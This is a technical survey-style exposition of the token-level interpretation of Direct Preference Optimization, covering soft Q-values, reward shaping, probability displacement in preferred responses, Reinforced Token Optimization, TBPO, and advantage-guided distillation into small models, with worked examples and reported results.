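Later authors use both conventions. Zhang writes the result as $Q = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(s)$, which keeps the reference term out of $Q$ and makes $\beta\log Z(s)$ the soft value. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), which uses logits directly as Q-values to train reasoning models, puts the reference term in the reward.

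It follows that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. Computing $V$ from the logits and solving the definition of $\tilde Q$ for $r$ gives that reward. This holds even for an untrained network, so the reward may be erratic and unrelated to what anyone wants. Preference training has to change the logits until the implied reward agrees with people's choices.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one. Each reward determines a single Q-function, which can be computed backwards from the ends of responses. Conversely, every Q-function has a matching reward, $r = Q - V(s')$, where $V$ is computed from $Q$. Two different rewards can't share a Q-function, because there must be a token at which they differ but after which they agree, whatever the continuation. $V(s')$ is then the same for both, so $Q = r + V(s')$ differs at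 that token. The proof requires that the process never return to an earlier state, which is true of text because each token lengthens the prefix. Earlier results of this kind, from imitation learning, relied on a discount factor below 1, which preference training of language models rarely uses.

The token probabilities alone determine the logits at each prefix only up to a constant. Adding the same number to all logits at a prefix doesn't change the policy, but it raises the implied reward of the token chosen there and lowers the reward of the previous token by the same amount. These reward changes are a difference in potential, so they don't change the best policy. At the prompt, where there is no earlier response token, the added number changes the total reward of every response to that prompt equally, so comparing those responses doesn't reveal it.

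Some later work applies this reading to models without any preference training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that the logits of a model trained only to predict the next token are optimal Q-values for a particular objective in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations, which is doubtful for text collected from the web. Another method, Q-RM, trains a separate model on preference data to output token-level Q-values, so that one network doesn't have to both generate text and score it.

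### From total reward back to the DPO loss

The token-level derivation applies the path-consistency equation of 2017 from the prompt to the end of a response. No reward follows the end, so $V(s_T) = 0$, and the total reward is the value of the prompt plus the soft advantages of all the tokens:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

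In the Bradley-Terry model, which compares the totals of two responses, $V(s_0)$ cancels because both responses start from the same prompt:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{y_w}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \sum_{y_l}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big).$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so each sum is the log-ratio of the whole response. When the trained model replaces $\pi^*$, the negative log-probability of the observed choices is again the DPO loss.

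Theorem 1 of the paper is about which rewards this form can express. Take any token-level reward $r$ that generates preferences through the Bradley-Terry model, or through the Plackett-Luce model, its extension to rankings of several responses. For any reference model and any $\beta > 0$, there is a policy $\pi$ such that

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

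The right-hand side differs from $r$ only by a potential difference, so the shaping theorem guarantees the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues add that the substitution also preserves preferences, because it lowers the total reward of every complete response by the same $V(s_0)$. DPO therefore loses no generality by fitting only advantage functions.

The result requires both responses to start from the same prompt, or the two values $V(s_0)$ won't cancel. Both must also be complete, because the value at the end of a fragment is generally not zero. For fragments, it matters whether people judge by reward collected or by regret, as Knox and colleagues argued.

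Finally, each token must lead to a single next state. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024), which derives the token-level result independently, shows that if a token can lead to more than one state, the sum contains an extra term at each step. This term is the difference between the value expected after an action and the value of the state that actually followed. It measures luck, and fitting log-ratios to the outcome would credit that luck to the model.

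The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the right reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that the data determine how closely the learned advantage matches the true one. In principle, the advantage form determines how a response's reward is divided among its tokens, which a single label leaves open. Any two token-level rewards that give every possible response the same total have the same optimal policy, and therefore the same log-ratio at every token. Unlimited comparisons covering all responses would therefore determine each token's advantage. A typical dataset has only two responses to a prompt, so in practice the division depends on how the network generalises from other prompts.

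### A response of two tokens

Suppose that every response consists of two tokens, each either a or b. The reference model is uniform, and $\beta = 1$. The response aa earns 2, ab earns 0, and ba and bb both earn 1. Working backwards gives the soft values:

$$V(\text{after a}) = \log\big(\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 e^0\big) = 1.434, \qquad V(\text{after b}) = \log\big(\tfrac12 e + \tfrac12 e\big) = 1,$$

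$$V(\text{prompt}) = \log\big(\tfrac12 e^{1.434} + \tfrac12 e^{1}\big) = 1.240.$$

The first token's advantage is the value after it minus 1.240, and the second token's is the reward minus the value before it.

| Response | Reward | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token | Sum | Reward − 1.240 | Probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | +0.194 | +0.566 | +0.760 | +0.760 | 0.53 |
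| ab | 0 | +0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 | −1.240 | 0.07 |
| ba | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | −0.240 | 0.20 |
| bb | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | −0.240 | 0.20 |

Under the reference model, both first tokens lead to an average reward of 1, so their ordinary advantages are zero. The soft advantage is higher for a because the optimal policy follows a first a with a second a 88% of the time. In Rafailov and colleagues' convention, the Q-values of the two first tokens are 0.741 and 0.307. A softmax over these Q-values gives probabilities of 0.61 for a and 0.39 for b. Multiplying the uniform reference probabilities by the exponentials of the soft advantages gives the same result.

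The advantages would be the same if the rewards came at other points but added up to the same totals. For instance, suppose the reward is 2 when a is the first token and −2 when b follows a. The value after a drops from 1.434 to −0.566, but the second token's advantages are still 0.566 and −1.434, and the first token's is still $2 - 0.566 - 1.240 = 0.194$.

The response ab fails because of its second token. A single preference label for ba over ab doesn't show this, and a DPO update on that pair would lower the probability of both tokens in ab. The training data need comparisons with aa to show that a was a good first token.

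### Planted errors and beam search

Rafailov and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, which they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. To see whether the token advantages were sensible, they planted errors in a correct summary and coloured each token by the log-ratio of its probability under the DPO-trained model to its probability under the fine-tuned model that training started from.

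In the main example, someone with a \$38,000 offer for an entry-level job asks whether to negotiate. The altered summary changes the offer to \$250,000 and the job to a management position. The wrong tokens received low scores, while those of the other tokens barely changed. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. Two more examples gave similar results, with a false knee injury in a runner's story and an iPhone in a post about video cameras.

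This suggests that a model can learn something about individual tokens from labels on whole summaries. But Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the illustration is only qualitative. They show a few examples with conspicuous factual errors and don't measure how often the lowest-scoring tokens are the wrong ones. Token credit also seems less stable than these examples suggest, since *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change considerably during training.

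The second experiment uses the theory to search for better text. Some systems explore several continuations while generating and use a separately trained value function to decide which to keep. Suppose that such a system looks for the $K+1$ tokens with the highest total of reward, reference term and remaining value. Substituting the log-ratio formula gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + V(s_{K+1}) = V(s_0) + \beta\sum_{t=0}^{K}\log\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t).$$

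Since $V(s_0)$ is the same for every candidate, the best sequence is the one with the highest probability under the optimal policy. If DPO training had reached that policy, the search would not need a value function. The search uses the log-probability rather than the log-ratio, so it still accounts for how likely the text is under the reference model.

Beam search looks for likely sequences by keeping a fixed number of partial responses, extending each by one token and retaining the most likely results. The experiment used 256 held-out posts and DPO models trained with three values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those people had preferred in the dataset. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points, about as much as other researchers had gained from search with a trained value function.

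With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, in which a more thorough search finds text that exploits errors in the learned reward. They suggest that using the DPO model only to rank another model's candidates may reduce the problem. The results fit the theory, but the experiments compare DPO models with and without search. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing likelier text in general, which could also help a model without preference training. The paper applies the same formula to methods that combine the probabilities of several models at decoding time.

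### Why preferred responses become less likely

By 2024, several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between them. Rafailov and colleagues argued that we should expect the probability of preferred responses to fall. DPO's implicit reward is the scaled log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model. Averaged over tokens that the reference model would write, it equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is zero when training starts and negative once the two models differ. Practitioners commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO, so those responses resemble the reference model's own writing and their average implicit reward has to go down.

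In the experiments, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell after such initial fine-tuning, while the gap between them widened. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero. Contrastive Preference Learning showed a similar pattern on a simulated robot task, where implicit rewards rose without initial fine-tuning.

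The identity constrains only the average log-ratio. In the two-token example, the log-ratios of the four responses average −0.240 under the uniform reference, but the best response's probability still rises from 0.25 to 0.53. The identity does not determine how far a preferred response's probability falls or which responses gain probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found large drops in an even simpler setting. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The probability of the preferred token dropped by at least 0.21 in all runs. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 on average at its lowest point, and the lost probability went mostly to variants such as "yes". When they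 trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

Initial fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because models without it gave similar results. The identity doesn't require drops this large either, since a model could satisfy the preference for "Yes" just by making "No" less likely. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors a model uses to represent tokens and prefixes. Each update moves the model's internal state towards the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. If the two vectors are similar, their shared components cancel, and the difference may point towards a token with another meaning. Similar internal representations have a comparable effect for longer responses.

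This can make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, the model's refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented this, and worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several other studies that also attribute the problem to similar pairs, although they measure similarity in different ways.

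A preferred response whose probability starts to fall during training seldom recovers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that, of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became less probable in each of the next three passes. The figure was 4.21% with a modified loss that strengthens the penalty on a response as its probability falls.

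A negative log-ratio doesn't by itself mark a token as bad, because good responses can also have a negative total log-ratio. If log-ratios are used as token rewards and the average token's log-ratio is negative, each extra token lowers the total reward on average, which favours short responses.

### Log-ratios as rewards for PPO

Zhong and colleagues turned the token-level reading into a training method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They first train a model $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ with DPO and freeze it. A second model $\pi$ then starts from the same reference model and learns by PPO on responses that it writes itself. Its reward for each token is

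$$r_t = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The first term is the advantage according to the DPO model, and the second is the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives a score for the whole response from a small reward model. Zhong and colleagues include this score because it keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

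Without that score, the method would aim for a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta_1/\beta_2}$. If the two coefficients were equal, this policy would be the DPO model itself, and PPO would add nothing. The main experiments used $\beta_1 = 0.05$ and $\beta_2 = 0.01$, which raises the ratio to the fifth power, so a response that DPO made twice as likely would have its weight multiplied by 32.

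The tests started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and used preference data from UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to varied requests. The win rates are corrected for the judge's bias towards length on AlpacaEval 2 and towards style on Arena-Hard. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model.

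| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, log-ratios paid at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, log-ratios paid at the end of the response | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| PPO with log-ratios as shaping only | 27.52 | 19.2 |

The last three rows show where the gain comes from. Adding the log-ratios to the reward later doesn't change a response's total reward or, in theory, the best policy, but the results get worse as the delay grows. The final variant subtracts the sum of all the log-ratios at the last token, so the total is just the reward model's score, as in ordinary PPO. It did about as well as RTO. The DPO model therefore helps mainly by giving PPO feedback early in each response, and the extra total reward it supplies matters little.

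The shaping theorem helps explain this. When the only true reward comes at the end, the advantages up to a prefix add up to $V(s_t) - V(s_0)$. The running sum of log-ratios therefore estimates, up to scale, how much the expected reward has risen since the prompt. PPO with log-ratios as shaping rewards uses this sum only as the potential, and the ideal potential is a value function. PPO's own critic often predicts such changes poorly, which may be why an outside estimate helps so much.

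RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data, and it kept improving after PPO had levelled off. Zhong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. With $n$ tokens in the vocabulary and responses of length $H$, a learner that sees only final scores may have to try all $n^H$ responses to find the best one. If it also sees exact token rewards, it can discard every continuation of a bad prefix at once. When the best response has probability at least $n^{-\xi}$ under a strong model whose log-probabilities serve as the rewards, $n^{\xi+1}$ trials are enough. For two tokens, length three and $\xi = 1$, that is four trials instead of eight. The calculation assumes exact rewards, which a DPO model doesn't supply.

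In a smaller test with Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge, RTO's summaries beat DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 67% of the time. Each comparison used only 100 posts. The PPO baseline was also weak, since it lost to the model it started from.

The log-ratios can also guide a second round of DPO training. *TGDPO* (2025) uses the token rewards of a first DPO model to set how far each token may move from the reference model. It reports gains over DPO of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench (a test of conversation), 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard.

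### Stating the preference token by token

All these methods keep the assumption that people compare whole responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, replace it with a preference model for each position. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), still uses ordinary labels on pairs of responses. It assumes that at position $t$ the next token of the preferred response beats the next token of the rejected one with probability

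$$P_t = \sigma(S_t^w - S_t^l),$$

where $S_t^w$ and $S_t^l$ are the scores of the two tokens, each computed at its own prefix. The score is a Q-function in the version TBPO-Q and an advantage in TBPO-A.

Both belong to the reference model, unlike the soft Q-function in DPO's derivation. They describe what happens if one chooses a token and then lets the reference model finish. The target policy maximises this quantity at each prefix, minus a KL penalty for that one token:

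$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}.$$

Solving for the two scores gives

$$Q_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta\log\frac{\pi^+}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta\log Z(s), \qquad A_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta\log\frac{\pi^+}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^+).$$

In DPO, the term that depends only on the state cancels because both responses share a prompt. In TBPO, the prefixes differ after the first token, so the term has to be estimated for each prefix. TBPO-Q trains a small extra network, the learned baseline, to predict $\log Z(s)$ from the language model's last hidden layer. TBPO-A removes $Z$ by normalising the advantages to average zero under the reference model, and estimates the remaining KL term from the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to a token.

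The loss averages over positions up to the end of the shorter response. Nguyen and colleagues derive it from a family of measures called Bregman divergences, which includes DPO's logistic loss as a special case. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises the loss on data covering all possibilities recovers $\pi^+$, which differs from the policy that DPO aims for. In the two-token example, the reference model's average reward is 1 after either first token, so $\pi^+$ keeps both at a probability of 0.5, whereas the optimum for the whole response gives one of them 0.61.

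The preference model is hard to take literally. It compares two responses position by position, but their fortieth tokens may belong to different topics, and a good response can contain worse individual choices than a bad one. The model defines the probability that one response beats another as the product of the probabilities at each position. For two equally good responses of two tokens each, that product is 0.25 in either direction, so the two probabilities sum to 0.5 instead of 1. Nguyen and colleagues describe the model as a surrogate for judgements of growing prefixes, and don't claim that better local choices always make a better response.

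It performed well as a training method. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning for two models. TDPO and TIS-DPO are earlier variants of DPO that constrain or weight individual tokens.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
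| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |
| TBPO without the prefix correction | not reported | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q, 10% of labels reversed | not reported | 67.47 |
| TBPO-A, 10% of labels reversed | not reported | 67.63 |

On Llama 3, removing the correction for differing prefixes eliminated about half the gain over DPO. The method of estimating the correction hardly matters, since TBPO-Q and TBPO-A scored almost the same. The largest gains came on reasoning tests. On grade-school mathematics problems, for example, Llama 3 scored 79.22 with TBPO-A and 74.20 with DPO. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to better early steps, but support the explanation with only two worked solutions.

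TBPO also scored higher than DPO with language-model judges. On 200 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, DeepSeek-V3 rated TBPO-A's answer above the dataset's preferred response 96.0% of the time, compared with 87.5% for DPO's, and TBPO's answers were shorter. Training on four H100 processors took 2 hours 38 minutes for TBPO-A, 2 hours 52 minutes for TBPO-Q and 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO.

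## Distilling a teacher's advantage into a small model, 2025

The token-level methods of 2024 computed advantages from a DPO-trained model and used them to train another model of the same size. A larger model should provide better log-ratios, and a small model needs them more because it often learns little from preference labels alone. In 2025, several groups looked for ways to teach a small model what a large one had learned from preference training.

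### Why small models gain little from DPO

A preference label doesn't identify which of several hundred tokens made one response better. A large model can use distinctions it already makes, such as that between a true statement and a plausible false one. A small model makes fewer of these distinctions, so it is more likely to learn a superficial difference between the responses. It can also reduce the DPO loss without learning to write better, because the loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of two given responses.

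*MedLLM* (2026) describes this outcome in a medical model with about 100 million parameters. DPO sharply widened the gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers, but accuracy changed little. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found that DPO gave small, task-dependent gains over ordinary fine-tuning in a model the size of GPT-2. Their student project covered only two tasks, detecting paraphrases and continuing Shakespearean sonnets.

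Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, attribute the problem to limited capacity. Poor settings probably explain part of it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports that the best settings for small models can differ greatly from those for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Retuning raised the win rates that preference training achieved on models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In *AlignDistil*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-1.5B with DPO, which raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 3.10% to 6.42% with $\beta = 0.1$, and to 10.72% with $\beta = 0.01$. On the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same change in $\beta$ made almost no difference.

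A preference-trained teacher can also help when no advantages are calculated. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models, found that ordinary distillation from a preference-tuned teacher was always substantially better, even after the student's own preference tuning. An advantage-based method therefore needs to beat both DPO and plain distillation from the same teacher.

### One teacher, before and after DPO

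Gao and colleagues call their method Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment, or ADPA. They first fine-tune both teacher and student on ordinary instruction data. They then train the teacher with DPO but keep a copy of the earlier version. The student writes a response to each training prompt, once, before its own training begins. Both versions of the teacher read these responses and give a probability to each candidate for the next token. The advantage of candidate $a$ at prefix $s$ is

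$$A(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ is the teacher after DPO and $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is the same teacher before it. Later work calls this log-ratio the teacher's policy shift. It is a soft advantage by the token-level derivation of DPO, although some of the same researchers later questioned how well such log-ratios credit individual tokens.

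The student $\pi_\theta$ then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid \hat s_t)\,A(\hat s_t,a)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the dataset. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, raises the student's expected advantage at each prefix $\hat s_t$ of its own text. Gao and colleagues drop $\beta$ from this loss, so $\gamma$ alone sets the scale of the log-ratio.

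The gradient of the second term is

$$-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid \hat s_t)\,A(\hat s_t,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid \hat s_t)\Big].$$

This is a policy gradient that sums exactly over candidate tokens instead of sampling one, so the choice among candidates adds no sampling noise. Gradient descent changes the logit of token $a$ in proportion to $\pi_\theta(a)\,[A(a)-\bar A]$, where $\bar A$ is the student's current expected advantage. A token's logit therefore increases only if its advantage is above the student's average.

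The gradient holds the prefixes fixed and omits each token's effect on later advantages. This is sound because an advantage already includes the token's expected effect on future reward. As a result, the student can't increase its reward from this term by writing longer responses.

The table shows the push on each logit, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta$ dropped, for an example with three candidate tokens in which the student agrees with the teacher's earlier version. The last row uses the DPO-trained teacher's log-probabilities instead of the log-ratios.

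| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, and teacher before DPO | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Teacher after DPO | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Log-ratio, after to before | −0.18 | +0.41 | −0.69 |
| Push on the logit | −0.08 | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Push without the earlier teacher | +0.16 | +0.05 | −0.20 |

Preference training made token 2 more likely, and ADPA promotes it. Without the earlier version of the teacher for comparison, training would promote token 1 most, even though DPO made it less likely. Token 1 is still the teacher's most probable choice because it was already very likely before preference training.

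Modern vocabularies are too large to store in full for every position of every response. LLaMA 3's has about 128,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues keep only the top 50 at each position, which reduces storage by a factor of more than 2,000. Those 50 usually hold most of the probability. But if the sum leaves out the other tokens, their advantage is in effect zero, and they gain probability wherever the student's average advantage is negative.

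### Preparing the student with DCKD

A weak student writes weak responses, and the teacher's advantages then describe prefixes that a better student would never reach. Gao and colleagues therefore also propose a first stage, Dual-Constrained Knowledge Distillation (DCKD), which trains the student to match the DPO-trained teacher on both responses of each preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DCKD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \alpha\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\big|_{y_w} + \sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\big|_{y_l}\Big].$$

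$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same fine-tuning term as before, and the two sums run over the prefixes of the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. At each prefix, the student learns the teacher's probabilities for the next token. In a rejected response, these include a low probability for the bad token that actually follows, so matching the teacher doesn't teach the student to write that response. The student also learns how to continue from a poor start, which it will often need to do.

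DCKD is plain distillation with a forward KL divergence, so it uses no advantages. ADPA+ applies ADPA to a student already trained with DCKD.

### How much the advantage adds

In one of the main experiments, LLaMA-3.1-8B taught LLaMA-3.2-1B using the preference dataset DPO-MIX-7K. The scores below are from MT-Bench, where a language model rates answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
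| Student with DPO | 3.40 |
| Student with ADPA | 3.88 |
| Student with ADPA+ | 4.02 |
| Teacher after DPO | 6.26 |

ADPA closes about a sixth of the gap between the DPO-trained student and the teacher, and ADPA+ closes a little over a fifth. These gains are useful, but most of the gap remains.

To test whether the earlier version of the teacher matters, Gao and colleagues removed it and used only the log-probabilities of the DPO-trained teacher. A language model compared the students trained this way with students trained by full ADPA. Those trained without the earlier teacher won 31.6%, 36.6% and 46.2% of comparisons for three student models. The 50% listed for ADPA is the assumed result of comparing it with itself. The first two differences are clear, but the third result is so close to 50% that a few hundred prompts would barely distinguish the methods.

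Comparing ADPA with PPO tests the value of covering many candidate tokens. PPO with the teacher's log-ratios as a reward for each sampled token won 40.0% of comparisons against ADPA. With the log-ratios combined into a single reward for the response, it won 27.7%. The higher win rate with per-token rewards fits earlier evidence that PPO learns better when it receives log-ratios early in a response. But PPO is sensitive to its settings, so part of ADPA's lead may come from the difficulty of tuning PPO on a small model.

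The results are less consistent on HelpSteer2, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Gao and colleagues write that ADPA beats all baselines there, but in their own results ADPA does not have the highest score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests.

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains when they reran ADPA with the same teacher and student models in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*. On DPO-MIX-7K, ADPA scored 3.73 on MT-Bench, against 3.70 for DPO. On HelpSteer2, it scored 3.57, below DPO's 3.77. ADPA still narrowly beat DPO in direct comparisons, where DPO won 47.0% on DPO-MIX-7K and 44.5% on HelpSteer2. Kwon and colleagues were testing a competing method and may have tuned ADPA less carefully than its inventors did. Even so, ADPA's gains over DPO seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

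### What stops the student from choosing one token

The expected advantage $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,A(a)$ is linear in the probabilities, so maximising it alone would put all the student's probability on the token with the highest advantage. In the three-token example, that is token 2, to which the teacher gives a probability of only 0.45. The KL-penalised problem behind the log-ratio has a solution that spreads probability across tokens. ADPA takes the advantage from that problem but leaves out the penalty, so the fine-tuning term has to keep the student from putting all its probability on one token.

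To see how well it can, suppose that both terms apply at the same prefix, where the fine-tuning text follows a distribution $p$. Setting the gradient for every logit to zero gives

$$\pi_\theta(a) = \frac{p(a)}{1-\gamma\,[A(a)-\bar A]}.$$

When $\gamma$ is small, this is close to the exponential solution for a KL penalty of strength $1/\gamma$ measured from $p$. If $p$ is the first row of the three-token table, the student converges to the following probabilities.

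| Weight $\gamma$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

At $\gamma = 1$, the student's probabilities end up near the teacher's, which are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. At higher values of $\gamma$, the student exaggerates the changes that preference training made to the teacher. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that scores declined once $\gamma$ exceeded 3.

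In practice, the restraint is weaker than the calculation suggests. The fine-tuning term applies to prefixes from the dataset, while the advantage term applies to prefixes from the student's own text. The two terms interact only through the shared parameters, so nothing directly restrains the student at the prefixes where the advantage term applies.

### What the teacher costs and what it assumes

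Gao and colleagues claim that the number of trials needed to find the best token at a prefix doesn't grow with the vocabulary or the length of the response (a sample complexity of $O(1)$), because the teacher supplies the advantages of all candidates at once.

The claim is correct for the student's training, but it leaves out the work of training the teacher. Someone has to collect preference pairs and run DPO on a model eight times the student's size, then run two versions of that model over all the student's text. Training the teacher with DPO still requires assigning credit from whole-response labels, which is just as difficult, but ADPA moves that problem to a model better able to solve it. The extra work is easiest to justify when one teacher is used to train many students. The $O(1)$ figure also depends on the teacher's log-ratios being right.

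Even a perfect teacher's soft advantage can mislead a student, because it assumes that an optimal policy, here the teacher, will write the rest of the response. For example, a word problem might be solvable either by setting up an equation or by trying small numbers. An 8-billion-parameter teacher may give the equation a high advantage because the teacher would solve it correctly. A 1-billion-parameter student might make an algebra mistake later, so it would do better by trying numbers. Running the teacher on the student's text ensures that the prefixes are ones the student reaches, but the advantage of each next token still assumes that the teacher will finish the response.

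*Ministral 3* reports a loosely related result from pretraining, where a smaller teacher produced better students than a much stronger one. Plain distillation does not use advantages, so misjudged advantages cannot be the cause there, but the result still shows that a better model is not always a better teacher.

The method also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, because a student that splits text into different tokens can't use the teacher's token-level advantages. *CTPD* (2026) addresses the general problem of mismatched vocabularies by aligning longer spans of text between the two models.

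### TVKD: the teacher's value as a margin

Kwon and colleagues object that adding a teacher's preferences among tokens to a student's objective can conflict with the preference data. Their method, Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), uses the teacher's soft value instead of its log-ratios. They compute the value from the logits $\ell$ of a DPO-trained teacher and reward each token for the change it causes:

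$$V_{\mathrm{T}}(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \psi(s,a) = V_{\mathrm{T}}(s') - V_{\mathrm{T}}(s).$$

This is a potential difference of the kind that Ng and colleagues proved harmless in 1999, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that it leaves DPO's optimal policy unchanged. The student trains on the existing preference pairs and never has to generate text. With a reference model, the loss is

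$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TVKD}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l) - \alpha\Big[\sum_{y_w}\psi - \sum_{y_l}\psi\Big]\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of a response under the student divided by its probability under the student's reference model, and $\alpha$ sets the teacher's influence.

The intermediate values in each response's sum cancel, and both responses start from the same prompt, so the bracket equals $V_{\mathrm{T}}(s_T^w) - V_{\mathrm{T}}(s_T^l)$, the difference between the teacher's values at the two end states. The teacher thus contributes one number per pair. If the teacher's value is 2 higher at the end of the preferred response and $\alpha = 0.7$, the student's implicit rewards must differ by an extra 1.4 to reach the same loss.

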